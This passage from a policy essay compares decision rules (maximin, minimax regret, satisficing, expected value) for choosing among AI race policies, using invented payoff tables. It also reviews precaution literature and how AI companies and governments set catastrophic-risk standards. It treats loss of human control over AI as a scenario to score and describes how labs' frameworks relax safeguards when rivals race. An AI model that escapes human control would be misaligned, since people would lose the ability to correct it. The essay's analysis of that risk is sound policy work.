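The rules require different amounts of information. Satisficing only requires officials to say whether each outcome is good enough, and maximin only requires them to rank the outcomes. Minimax regret requires them to say how much better one outcome is than another and to compare those differences across columns, which is difficult for the results of an AI race. If officials squared every score because they thought good outcomes were further apart than the table suggests, "Race and deny" would have a lower maximum regret than "Cap now" instead of tying with it. Maximin would rank the policies as before, and so would satisficing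 if the officials also squared the standard.

### Policies that nobody would choose

The best-known weakness of minimax regret is that its ranking of two policies can depend on which other policies are considered. Suppose someone proposes "Shut down", a ban on all AI development that scores 75 in a shared-hazard race and 5 in each of the others. It would not rank first under any rule. But it raises the best available score in the shared-hazard column from 70 to 75, which raises the largest regret of "Race and deny" from 60 to 65. The largest regret of "Cap now" stays at 60 because it occurs in the decisive-prize column. The two policies were tied, and "Cap now" now ranks ahead even though neither policy's scores have changed.

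A different proposal could have the opposite effect. A crash programme that scored 90 in the decisive-prize column and 5 elsewhere would raise the largest regret of "Cap now" to 70 and leave that of "Race and deny" at 60. Anyone who knew the government ranked policies by regret would have a reason to propose extreme policies, even ones they did not want adopted.

"Hedge" has a safer lead. If scores can't exceed 100, its regret can't exceed 50, whatever policies the government adds. The other two already have a regret of 60, so "Hedge" can lose its lead only to a new policy with a smaller maximum regret.

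RAND's approach often combines regret with satisficing by looking for policies whose regret is small in many futures. The results also depend on which policies are on the menu. If the standard is a regret of no more than 20, "Hedge" meets it in four columns and "Cap now" in three. Adding "Shut down" to the menu raises the regret of "Hedge" in a shared-hazard race from 20 to 25, so "Hedge" then meets the standard in only three columns and ties with "Cap now".

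Mogensen and Thorstad therefore prefer a fixed standard, which a policy meets or misses regardless of the alternatives. They think it also suits catastrophes, which are just as bad when they are unavoidable. Lempert and colleagues defend regret on the ground that leaders want choices that won't look foolish in retrospect compared with the alternatives. Many leaders do want this, but it is a weak reason to let the inclusion of a hopeless proposal change which of two serious ones ranks higher.

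Starr's original rule has a related problem. It takes every way of dividing 100 percent between the columns, weights them equally, and picks the policy that most often has the highest expected score. In the worked example, "Hedge" comes first in about 52 percent of the divisions, "Cap now" in 40 percent and "Race and deny" in 8 percent. But if the government listed two slightly different versions of "Hedge", each might come first in only about 26 percent, and "Cap now" would win. Mogensen and Thorstad compare this to an election in which two similar candidates split the vote. Counting the futures in which a policy meets a fixed standard works more like approval voting, where people can vote for every candidate they find acceptable, so adding a similar policy doesn't lower another policy's count.

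### No rule meets every condition

In 1954 the mathematician John Milnor showed that no rule for choosing without probabilities can meet every condition that seems reasonable. The conflict appears with just four of his conditions, if one also assumes that the ranking is consistent and that a policy with higher scores everywhere is better:

- The order in which the columns are listed should not matter.
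- Adding a new policy should not change how the old ones rank against each other.
- Giving every policy the same bonus in one column should not change the ranking, because the bonus comes whatever the government chooses.
- Listing the same column twice should not change the ranking.

In a comparison limited to the decisive-prize and shared-hazard columns, "Race and deny" scores 80 and 10, and "Cap now" scores 20 and 70. Subtracting 20 points from both policies in the first column and 10 from both in the second leaves "Race and deny" with 60 and 0, and "Cap now" with 0 and 60. The policies now have the same two scores in opposite columns, so a rule that meets the first three conditions must rank them equally.

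Now suppose an analyst splits the decisive-prize race into two columns, one for an early prize and one for a late prize, with the same scores in each. The comparison becomes 60, 60 and 0 against 0, 0 and 60. The first three conditions now favour "Race and deny", which has two gains of 60 to its rival's one. But the condition about repeated columns requires the tie to remain, so no rule can satisfy all four.

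A government that accepts the first three conditions must in effect rank policies by their average score. This is Laplace's rule, which treats every column as equally likely, and it breaks the condition about repeated columns. The full table of four race structures shows how each of the other rules also breaks at least one condition.

| Rule | Change to the table | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 30 extra points for every policy in the shared-hazard column | "Race and deny" overtakes "Cap now" |
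| Minimax regret | "Shut down" joins the menu | "Cap now" breaks its tie with "Race and deny" |
| Satisficing | A second decisive-prize column | "Race and deny" draws level with "Cap now" |
| Average score | A second decisive-prize column | "Race and deny" overtakes "Cap now" |

"Hedge" stays first in all four cases, so the choice of rule matters mainly to a government that has rejected "Hedge" and has to choose between the other two.

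Which failure matters most depends on how people build the table. The boundaries between kinds of AI race are partly arbitrary, so rules that depend on the number of columns can let whoever draws the boundaries influence the ranking. Maximin and minimax regret avoid this problem. But maximin's ranking can change after an improvement unrelated to the choice of policy, such as better public defences that raise every policy's score in a shared-hazard race.

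A government could go further and ignore the columns, considering only the set of outcomes each policy might produce. Ben Larbi, Konieczny and Marquis show that, in this case, the only rules that meet two natural conditions are those based on a policy's best and worst outcomes. Only the lowest and highest scores for "Hedge", 50 and 70, would then matter, and its other two would be irrelevant. That seems to waste information when analysts know something about how each policy would do in each kind of race.

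### Comparisons on real problems

Researchers have tested these rules mostly on environmental decisions. Lempert and Collins (2007), in *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, used a simple computer model of a lake. A community can add pollution to the lake, but above some unknown level the lake may suddenly and perhaps irreversibly fill with algae. They compared maximising expected utility, the precautionary principle and three approaches to robustness. The first robust approach gave up some optimal performance to depend less on assumptions, the second satisficed over a wide range of futures, and the third kept options open. All three identified similar strategies. These could be preferable to optimal strategies if the uncertainty was deep enough and there were enough policies to choose from.

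In a later study of a similar lake problem, *Many-objective robust decision making for managing an ecosystem*, the strategy with the highest expected utility did far worse under deep uncertainty. Ranking strategies by expected utility alone also hid the trade-off between pollution and economic benefits.

Other comparisons found less agreement. In 2015 Herman and colleagues compared water plans using two regret-based measures and two satisficing-based ones. According to McPhail and colleagues, the choice of measure could significantly change which plan ranked best, though the two regret measures tended to agree.

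McPhail and colleagues ran a broader test in 2018 on three water problems. For Adelaide in Australia, they compared 72 plans for increasing the water supply across 125 scenarios of future climate. For Lake Como in Italy, they compared 19 ways of operating the lake across 28 scenarios, judging flood protection and irrigation separately. For the Waas, an imaginary river based on part of the Rhine delta, they compared 11 flood plans across 3,000 scenarios. In each case, they took every pair of plans and checked how often two rules ranked the pair the same way.

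| Case and measure | Maximin and minimax regret | Maximin and average | Minimax regret and average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adelaide, water supply | 46% | 41% | 95% |
| Como, flooding | 98% | 95% | 95% |
| Como, irrigation | 90% | 90% | 94% |
| Waas, flood damage | 98% | 98% | 100% |
| Waas, casualties | 89% | 100% | 89% |

The rules agreed on at least 89 percent of pairs everywhere except Adelaide, where maximin differed sharply from the others. Many of the Adelaide plans had a reliability of zero in their worst scenario, meaning supply never met demand. Maximin uses only that scenario, so it ranked those plans as equal, while the other rules could still distinguish them. Much of the disagreement therefore came from ties rather than opposite rankings. Maximin would also produce ties among AI policies if most of them could end in the same disaster.

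These percentages support using several rules together, but they don't show how often the rules ranked the same plan first. Two rules could rank 95 percent of pairs the same way and still put different plans at the top. The comparison also leaves out the number of futures in which a plan meets a set standard, so there is less evidence on satisficing. None of these cases included a rival who could respond to the plan.

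According to McPhail and colleagues, rules tend to agree when they process the scores in similar ways and when one policy does better than another fairly consistently across the futures. A policy that is ahead in every future will be ahead under any of the rules in the table. Disagreement is more likely when each policy does very well in some futures and very badly in others, as "Race and deny" and "Cap now" do. Maximin and satisficing both rank "Cap now" higher, minimax regret ranks the two equally, and small changes to the table can reverse the order.

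They also suggest matching the rule to the decision. Satisficing suits a city that must not run out of water, because the city has a limit it can't cross. Regret is a better guide when the worry is paying for expensive works that turn out to be unnecessary. By the same reasoning, regret suits a decision about how much to spend on verification research, which could also prove unnecessary. Satisficing suits a requirement that people keep control of AI systems, although governments would still have to agree on the standard to meet.

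### The reply from expected value

Supporters of expected value object that refusing to state probabilities only hides them. The philosopher John Broome, whom Mogensen and Thorstad quote on climate policy, accepts that the evidence doesn't settle the probabilities. He thinks governments should use their best estimates anyway, because he considers expected value theory very well founded.

The objection about hidden probabilities is strongest against satisficing. "Race and deny" meets the standard in two of the four kinds of race, "Cap now" in three and "Hedge" in all four. Ranking the policies by these counts is equivalent to ranking them by their chance of meeting the standard when all four kinds of race are equally likely. An official who thinks a decisive-prize race is three times as likely as any other kind should give it three times the weight, which puts "Race and deny" ahead of "Cap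 now".

Mogensen and Thorstad think the objection might be avoided if the rule counts probability estimates instead of futures. The weights then need not be probabilities, because perhaps none of the estimates is correct. They find the objection harder to avoid when the rule counts futures, since exactly one of those will happen.

Maximin and minimax regret don't count how many kinds of race favor a policy, but a supporter of expected value can still ask which probabilities would justify the policies these rules choose. The policy that scores 51 in every kind of race beats "Hedge" by one point in a shared-hazard race and loses to it by at least nine points in every other kind, so it has the higher expected score only if the probability of a shared-hazard race is above 90 percent. Maximin chooses it without requiring anyone to defend a probability that high.

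"Hedge" does better on the same test. If the other kinds of race are equally likely, "Cap now" has a higher expected score than "Hedge" when the probability of a shared hazard is above 37 percent or that of a misperceived race is above 45 percent. "Race and deny" does so when the probability of a decisive prize is above 59 percent. Choosing "Hedge" therefore means either assuming that none of these probabilities is above its threshold or accepting a lower expected score to protect against a mistaken estimate.

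## When catastrophic outcomes decide the ranking

"Hedge" came first under every rule in the worked example, where no policy scored below 10. Many people in the AI debate fear outcomes far worse than any in that example, such as permanently losing control of an AI system or living under a rival state that has won the race. Adding such outcomes to the table can change which policy comes first.

### Two opposed catastrophes

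Suppose "Race and deny" scores −1,000 in a shared-hazard race because it leads to a loss of control. "Hedge" scores −400 there because it reduces the danger without removing it. "Cap now" prevents the loss of control, but it scores −300 in a decisive-prize race because it lets a rival win and dominate the country. The other scores stay the same.

| Policy | Decisive prize | Shared hazard | Misperceived | Fast copy | Largest regret |
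|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race and deny | 80 | −1,000 | 40 | 50 | 1,070 |
| Cap now | −300 | 70 | 80 | 60 | 380 |
| Hedge | 60 | −400 | 70 | 65 | 470 |

The best policy under both maximin and minimax regret is now "Cap now". If domination by a rival scored −500 instead of −300, the largest regret of "Cap now" would be 580, and the best policy under both rules would be "Hedge". Two officials could therefore agree on every other number in the table and still want different policies because they disagree about how bad domination would be.

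Satisficing can't settle their disagreement. With a standard of 50, "Cap now" and "Hedge" each pass in three structures, whether domination scores −300 or −30,000. Lowering the standard to zero only adds "Race and deny" to the tie, because each policy ends in catastrophe in exactly one structure.

One reason to rank a loss of control as worse is that it could kill everyone, while people under a foreign power might one day regain their freedom. But a regime with very advanced AI could be much harder to overthrow than past ones. The moratorium model of Roussel and colleagues is tilted towards ranking a loss of control as worse, because a catastrophe can be as bad as one likes but a state that loses safely never scores below zero. If losing safely could score −1, as bad as a safe victory is good, restraint would be much harder to justify under their formulas. For two evenly matched states, the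 catastrophe penalty at which pausing becomes the better choice would rise from 1.6 to 4.2 if the rival pauses, and from 8.9 to 18.7 if the rival races.

A ranking by expected score would also depend on how likely each catastrophe is. If domination scores −300 and the small differences in the other columns are ignored, "Cap now" has a higher expected score than "Hedge" when a shared-hazard race is at least about 77 percent as likely as a decisive-prize race. If a shared-hazard race were twice as likely as a decisive-prize race, "Cap now" would stay ahead until domination scored about −880.

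The scores may already include probabilities. The −400 for "Hedge" could be an average, with a 40 percent chance of losing control (−1,000) and a 60 percent chance of an outcome worth zero. Strict maximin uses the worst possible outcome instead of the average, so it would score "Hedge" at −1,000. "Cap now" would then rank first even with domination at −500. A government that uses maximin to avoid arguing about probabilities should check that its table doesn't already depend on them.

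### A future that no policy can repair

The original table could also include a future in which disaster happens whatever the government does, perhaps because a developer in another country loses control of its system. In that future, "Race and deny" scores −1,000, "Cap now" −1,005 and "Hedge" −1,002.

| Policy | Worst score | Largest regret | Futures that meet the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and deny | −1,000 | 60 | 2 |
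| Cap now | −1,005 | 60 | 3 |
| Hedge | −1,002 | 20 | 4 |

Maximin ranks "Race and deny" first for a two-point advantage in a doomed world, although "Hedge" scores 40 points more in a shared-hazard race. No one could estimate the harm from such a disaster to within two points. Minimax regret and satisficing still rank "Hedge" first because the doomed world barely separates the three policies. None has a regret above five there, and none meets the satisficing standard.

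The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes a similar case from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. A lake seems to be dying, and scientists disagree about whether adding iron acetate would save it. The death of the lake scores −12, and the harm the iron would do to land animals that drink the water scores −5.

| Action | Iron saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway |
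|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Adding the iron is the better choice under minimax regret, because its largest regret is five, compared with seven for doing nothing. Doing nothing is better under maximin, because its worst outcome is −12, compared with −17 for adding the iron. Adding the iron would be better under maximin too if the table left out the third column, in which nothing can save the lake.

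Hansson defends maximin here because he thinks precaution means avoiding the worst cases. Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret, which puts some weight on the benefits a decision-maker gives up. Hansson's view is more convincing for the lake, where the iron could do real additional harm, than for an AI policy that makes a thousand-point catastrophe only two points less bad.

### When maximin is reasonable

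The best-known objection to maximin comes from *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (Harsanyi 1975), the economist John Harsanyi's review of John Rawls's theory of justice. Harsanyi imagined someone choosing between a dull, badly paid job in New York and an excellent one in Chicago. The Chicago job requires a flight, and the plane might crash. Maximin therefore requires taking the New York job, however unlikely a crash is and however much better the Chicago job would be. The same reasoning would forbid ever crossing a street. Harsanyi accepted that maximin sometimes gives sensible advice, but only when maximising expected value would give about as good a result.

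Rawls had not recommended maximin for general use. He called it a rule of thumb for special circumstances and named three features that make it plausible. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner used these as the basis of a precautionary principle and added a fourth:

- Decision-makers have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- They care little about anything they could gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
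- The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The threats are realistic.

Gardiner illustrates the idea with two options. The first either pays you $100 or gets you shot, and the second either pays you $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, the second is clearly more sensible, since an extra $50 isn't worth the risk of being shot.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives maximin a limited defence. In *Maximin* (2020), he says it is generally a "terrible idea" for regulation because it will probably make people worse off. But in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, he rejects the common objection that anyone who uses maximin must be infinitely averse to risk. That objection assumes people have probabilities to work with, and sometimes they don't.

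Sunstein also thinks Gardiner's conditions are so demanding that the principle risks being trivial, since people should obviously avoid a catastrophe if they give up almost nothing they care about by doing so. He would instead weigh how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes against how much a government loses by avoiding it. Maximin's choice in the doomed future fails this test, because "Race and deny" gains two points and gives up as many as 40. The test is less helpful with opposed catastrophes. "Hedge" does 360 points better than "Cap now" in a decisive-prize race and 470 points worse in a shared-hazard race, so a government loses a great deal by avoiding either disaster.

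A government may also face many possible catastrophes. Sunstein imagines a society with up to a thousand of them, all with unknown probabilities. If it followed maximin, it might spend everything on preventing one of them and have nothing left for a very serious hazard with a 90 percent chance of occurring.

### Whether AI competition meets Gardiner's conditions

The first condition is mostly met. Roussel and colleagues cite evidence that, among more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe such as a permanent loss of control. That shows serious concern, but it isn't a reliable probability. Sunstein doubts that anyone has a sound basis for choosing between 10 and 60 percent as the chance of AI causing horrific harm within 50 years. But a government may not need a precise figure to choose between "Cap now" and "Hedge". It only has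 to judge roughly how likely a shared-hazard race is compared with a decisive-prize race.

The second condition is much harder to meet, because most governments care a great deal about the benefits of AI. Sunstein warns that eliminating AI's worst-case scenarios would also eliminate extraordinary gains in wealth, health and safety. The economist Jonathan Aldred instead interprets the condition to mean that some losses are so bad that no gain can make up for them. On this reading, a person could value new medicines highly and still refuse to risk human extinction for them. But this reading doesn't help when avoiding one catastrophe means accepting a greater risk of another.

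The third condition creates the biggest problem. "Race and deny" could certainly have an unacceptable outcome, but according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the minimum that maximin guarantees must also be acceptable. In the first altered table, that minimum is domination by a rival. In the original table, where "Cap now" scored 20 in a decisive-prize race, the minimum might be tolerable. Gardiner's principle therefore supports a cap mainly for people who think they could live with a rival's victory.

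The fourth condition is probably met. The evidence from 2026 doesn't strongly support either threat, but neither is far-fetched enough to ignore.

### Precaution for slowing down and for racing

The philosopher Neil Manson warned that precaution can be used to argue for opposite actions. *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) explains that he considered a "catastrophe principle", which requires action against any catastrophe that is merely possible. Manson compared it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God in case unbelievers suffer forever. But for all anyone knows, God might punish those who believe only to protect themselves. Similarly, any precaution might itself lead to catastrophe. Proponents of opposing AI policies don't need far-fetched examples, because each side can already cite a serious risk of catastrophe.

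Precaution is more familiar as an argument for slowing down. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a work on international law, argues that Sunstein's "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" would justify regulating AI to reduce existential risk, even without conclusive evidence of the threat. The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". This places the burden of proof on developers. The 1998 Wingspread statement, one of the best-known versions of the precautionary principle, likewise places it on those who want to carry out a risky activity.

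The American Enterprise Institute's objection that an American moratorium would help China can also be made into a precautionary argument. If a Chinese victory would be catastrophic and nobody can be sure that China would stop, the United States should keep racing, and anyone who wants a pause bears the burden of proof. Both arguments rest on the premise that uncertainty is no excuse for ignoring a grave threat, so the precautionary principle gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

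In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, RAND researchers Chorev and Predd (2025) argue that Washington should prepare for AI-driven crises even without being certain how the technology will develop. They note that the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine each upset an American president's plans. Policymakers could foresee many of the forces behind these events but had mostly failed to plan for the hardest cases. Chorev and Predd recommend practical steps to reduce the risks of AI and to "turbocharge U.S. competitiveness". Preparing for several bad outcomes, as they recommend, is different from choosing a policy by its single worst outcome. Some steps to increase competitiveness could also make a shared hazard worse.

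Turner and Hartzell distinguish four kinds of precaution: abstaining from an activity, making harm less likely, limiting the harm, and repairing the damage afterwards. "Cap now" is a form of abstaining. Safety research can make a loss of control less likely, and resilience can limit the damage from an attack or an accident. Neither requires a country to stop developing AI, so both are less likely than a cap to bring about the opposite catastrophe. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) criticises Gardiner's principle on related grounds, arguing that a varied set of practices from navigation captures people's intuitions about precaution better than a single rule.

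### Fat tails

Extreme outcomes can also dominate a calculation that does use probabilities. In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman showed how this could happen with climate change. His argument relied on a probability distribution with a fat tail, in which the chance of an outcome falls only slowly as the outcome gets worse. Under his assumptions, the expected loss had no finite value, so society should be willing to pay almost anything to reduce the danger.

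For example, each in a series of possible disasters might be ten times as bad as the one before but only a fifth as likely. The first causes 10 units of harm with a 20 percent chance, which adds 2 units to the expected harm. The second causes 100 units with a 4 percent chance and adds 4, the third adds 8, and the total grows without limit. If each disaster were instead a twentieth as likely as the one before, each contribution would be half the previous one and the total would be finite.

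Critics, including the economists William Nordhaus and Robert Pindyck, objected that the result depends on letting harm grow without limit. People don't act as if they would pay any amount to make human extinction very slightly less likely. If harm is limited, the expected harm is finite. In the example, it is 34 units if no disaster can cause more than 10,000, and 142 units if the limit is a million. Weitzman accepted that a limit would produce a finite answer, but thought the answer would depend heavily on the limit chosen. The critics are right that fat tails don't justify unlimited spending, but their solution requires someone to put a number on the worst possible outcome.

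Losing control of AI and being dominated by a rival could both have a fat tail of harm. If the expected harm of each were unlimited, expected value could not rank "Race and deny" against "Cap now". Good outcomes might have a fat tail as well. Sunstein lists fat tails among the conditions that can make maximin attractive, but he also warns regulators about "miracles", technologies with a small or unknown chance of enormous benefits.

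### Limits, orderings and mixtures

A government could set a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe and choose the best policy that stays within it. Sunstein cites experiments by Frohlich and Oppenheimer in which most people, asked how to distribute goods and services, wanted to maximise average welfare as long as nobody fell below a minimum. He thinks a similar minimum makes sense for precautions against risk.

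In the first altered table, "Race and deny" and "Hedge" both lead to catastrophe in a shared-hazard race, and "Cap now" leads to catastrophe in a decisive-prize race. Suppose the government limits the acceptable chance of catastrophe to 10 percent. If the chance of a shared-hazard race is 20 percent and the chance of a decisive-prize race is 5 percent, only "Cap now" meets the limit. If both chances are above 10 percent, no policy meets it, and the government has to raise the limit or find a better policy. A simple limit also treats −400 and −1,000 as equally bad, and it requires the probabilities that maximin was supposed to avoid.

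A government could instead use a lexical ordering, considering one aim first and using the next only to break ties. If it put preventing a loss of control first, it would choose "Cap now", however bad domination would be. But Harsanyi's objection applies here too, because the government would also have to accept guaranteed domination to reduce the chance of losing control by one in a billion.

Rawls's lexical version of maximin compares the second-worst outcomes when the worst ones are equal. This tie-break doesn't apply to the doomed future as scored, because −1,000 is still slightly better than −1,002. If officials admitted that they couldn't tell such disasters apart and scored them all at −1,000, the rule would compare the next-worst scores of 10, 20 and 50, and choose "Hedge".

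A mixed rule gives the worst case extra weight without making it the only thing that matters. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) shows how to modify philosophical defences of worst-case reasoning to support such a position. One mixed rule takes a weighted average of each policy's worst score and its average score. In the table with the doomed future, "Hedge" then wins unless the worst score gets more than about 86 percent of the weight. Mixing does not settle the choice between opposed catastrophes, however. "Cap now" wins under any mixture if domination scores −300, because it has both the best worst score and the best average, and "Hedge" wins for the same reason if domination scores −500.

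### Leaving out implausible futures

Many of these problems would disappear if governments could leave implausible catastrophes out of the table. In the first altered table, all three rules lead to "Cap now" if the decisive-prize column is removed, and to "Hedge" if the shared-hazard column is removed. The choice of policy can therefore depend on which threats governments consider realistic.

Without using probability, it's difficult to decide which catastrophes to keep in the table. The philosopher David Resnik tries by asking whether scientific arguments support considering a threat plausible, for example because it fits with established knowledge or has a precedent. By his standard, a threat can be plausible even if it almost certainly won't happen, so the table may still include too many catastrophes. Turner and Hartzell point out the opposite danger, that a principle requiring strong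 evidence of a threat can't be used in the uncertain cases it was designed for.

A less abrupt approach gives each future a weight between zero and one. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, use such weights to express how fully a future belongs among the possibilities. Unlike probabilities, the weights don't have to add up to one, so an official can take one future more seriously without taking another less seriously.

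Weighted regret multiplies each regret by the weight of its future. If a decisive-prize race has a weight of 1 in the first altered table and a shared-hazard race has a weight of 0.5, the largest weighted regret is 535 for "Race and deny", 380 for "Cap now" and 235 for "Hedge". "Hedge" therefore replaces "Cap now" as the winner, as it would at any shared-hazard weight below about 0.81.

Weighted maximin often works badly, as Dominitz and Manski show. In the original table, where all the scores are positive, "Race and deny" wins if a decisive-prize race is given a weight of 0.1. Its worst weighted score is 8, against 6 for "Hedge" and 2 for "Cap now". If the weight is raised to one, "Hedge" wins. The government would thus abandon the best policy for a decisive-prize race because it had given that race more weight.

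As Dominitz and Manski say, their weights are formally different from probabilities, but an official who has to explain why a shared hazard deserves a weight of 0.9 and not 0.7 will probably talk about how likely it is. Dominitz and Manski leave open whether decision-makers will find the weights useful, and they plan to study how people choose weights.

They also give some weight to futures that nobody has listed. Suppose domination scores −500, which puts "Hedge" ahead of "Cap now". Suppose also that continued AI development could bring an unforeseen disaster in which "Hedge" scores up to 1,000 points less than "Cap now". Under weighted regret, "Cap now" regains the lead if this unlisted future has a weight above 0.58. The calculation leaves out surprises that a cap could bring, such as a secret AI programme or a war over suspected cheating. Giving those weight could put "Hedge" back in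 the lead.

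## Who decides what outcome is acceptable

Satisficing and scenario discovery both require a standard for what counts as good enough. In the original worked example, "Hedge" met a standard of 50 in all four race structures. The table shows the number of structures in which each policy would meet other standards.

| Pass mark | Race and deny | Cap now | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
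| 50 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 60 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 70 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 80 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With the same scores, "Hedge" wins outright if the threshold for an acceptable outcome is 50, and "Cap now" wins outright if it is 70. At 80, "Hedge" doesn't pass in any kind of race, because it avoids bad results without producing excellent ones. Two officials who agree on every score can therefore still disagree about a cap, because one would accept 50 and the other wouldn't. They may not realize that this is why they disagree, and may spend months arguing about which kind of race they are in.

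### One score or several

People judge an outcome by several things, including the chance of catastrophe, their country's power relative to its rivals, its prosperity and its citizens' liberty. Liberty matters here because a state could make AI safer by watching every researcher and data centre. Suppose "Hedge" comes in a fast and a slow version, with these invented scores in a shared-hazard race:

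| Version | Safety | Relative power | Prosperity | Liberty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 20 | 80 | 70 | 30 | 50 |
| Slow | 70 | 40 | 45 | 45 | 50 |

Both versions would score 50 in the payoff table. An average lets power and wealth make up for danger, and the weights determine by how much. If safety counted double, the fast version would score 44 and the slow one 54.

Separate pass marks keep the trade-off visible. If every part has to reach 40, the slow version passes and the fast one fails on safety and liberty. If a defence official insists on 60 for relative power, neither version passes. The official then has to argue openly for accepting more danger, accept less power or look for a better policy.

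Each additional mark also makes every policy harder to approve. If the results were independent, a policy that meets each of four marks in 80 percent of futures would meet all four in only 41 percent. Anyone who can add a demanding mark to the list can therefore come close to vetoing a policy.

### Standards that companies set for themselves

AI developers mostly decide for themselves how much catastrophic risk from their systems is acceptable. Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to keep the risk from its models at an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped that promise from its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace.

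Some of Anthropic's promises about "highly capable" models, which could replace all of its researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress, now depend on the state of the race. If Anthropic has such a model and a clear lead, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If all its close competitors have strong safety measures, it will match them, delaying development if it must. It makes no such promise for a close race against competitors without strong safety measures, although it says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases. A firm standard would be most useful in that kind of race, but following it would also put Anthropic at the greatest disadvantage.

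*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the research organisation GovAI, concludes that being honest about such constraints is better than making commitments a company won't follow. That is reasonable, but it leaves the public without a limit that holds when competitors behave badly.

OpenAI has also changed how much risk it will accept. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had once ruled out releasing any model that presented more than a "medium" risk. In April 2025, OpenAI said it would consider releasing a high-risk model with suitable safeguards, and even a critical-risk one if a rival had already released something similar. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards in response to a rival only if it announces the change, doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remains more protective than the rival. If every company adopted this rule, one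 careless release could still lead all the others to lower their safeguards to just above the careless company's.

In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds in it, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company that rewrites its limits as it reaches them is learning from experience or making room for its next product.

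At OpenAI, the chief executive, or someone he designates, accepts any remaining risk and can decide without the internal safety group. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide, but the board and a separate trust must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that competitors already pose. Outside reviewers can publish criticism of Anthropic's reasoning but can't block a release.

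### Laws, an accord and a proposal

Companies and lawmakers also disagree about how much harm counts as a catastrophe.

| Standard | Harm it covers |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Severe harm to or death of "many" people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| OpenAI's framework for complying with Californian and EU rules | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident |
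| Anthropic, 2026 | The most severe harms, such as threats to human existence |

The first row comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* and the third from OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. An accident that killed 100 people would count under the third row but fall well below the threshold OpenAI uses for its own decisions.

None of these definitions specifies how unlikely the harm must be. To meet its legal duties, OpenAI weighs the scale and probability of harm against its safeguards and documents why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The law therefore requires the company to have a standard but lets it decide much of the content. According to GovAI, company frameworks were also a foundation for the Californian, New York and EU laws.

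The White House accord of 29 September 2026 leaves even more to the companies. The heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves". Under the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), auditors assess whether controls "are operating as intended". Each company decides what its controls are intended to do, so a developer with weak controls could pass if they worked as designed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord is voluntary and names no common auditor or testing method. The companies will meet regularly to set standards themselves.

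On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. This amounts to making human control a separate requirement that no amount of prosperity can offset.

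InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants society to decide where the limits should be, but leaves open who would enforce them and what governments would do. OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist admits that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. If regulators used it alone, a company could stay within the limit while its systems became much more capable.

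### What the public and Beijing have said

Voters appear to want a stricter standard than Washington does. Wiblin reports that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development, and that 67 percent think AI is advancing too quickly while 2 percent think it is advancing too slowly. The four-in-five figure matches a Gallup poll from spring 2025, whose question covered rules for AI safety and data security together, so people worried only about their personal data could also agree. Neither result shows what chance of catastrophe people would accept, or whether they would still want slower development if it meant China would lead.

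Strong public support may not be enough to change the law. After the November 2026 elections, the Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 and 67, so they would need up to 40 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. Wiblin expects a shocking incident to change the politics, perhaps so much that people come to want interference with AI companies for its own sake. A standard that Congress wrote the week after such an incident could be very different from one it wrote now.

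Xi Jinping's position that AI must always stay under human control sounds close to OpenAI's. But China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which he announced in October 2023, also says that all countries have an equal right to develop AI and opposes exclusive groups that hold others back. Beijing's public standard therefore covers both safety and relative power, and an American plan that kept AI under control by keeping China behind would meet only the safety part.

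### Numbers from nuclear power and aviation

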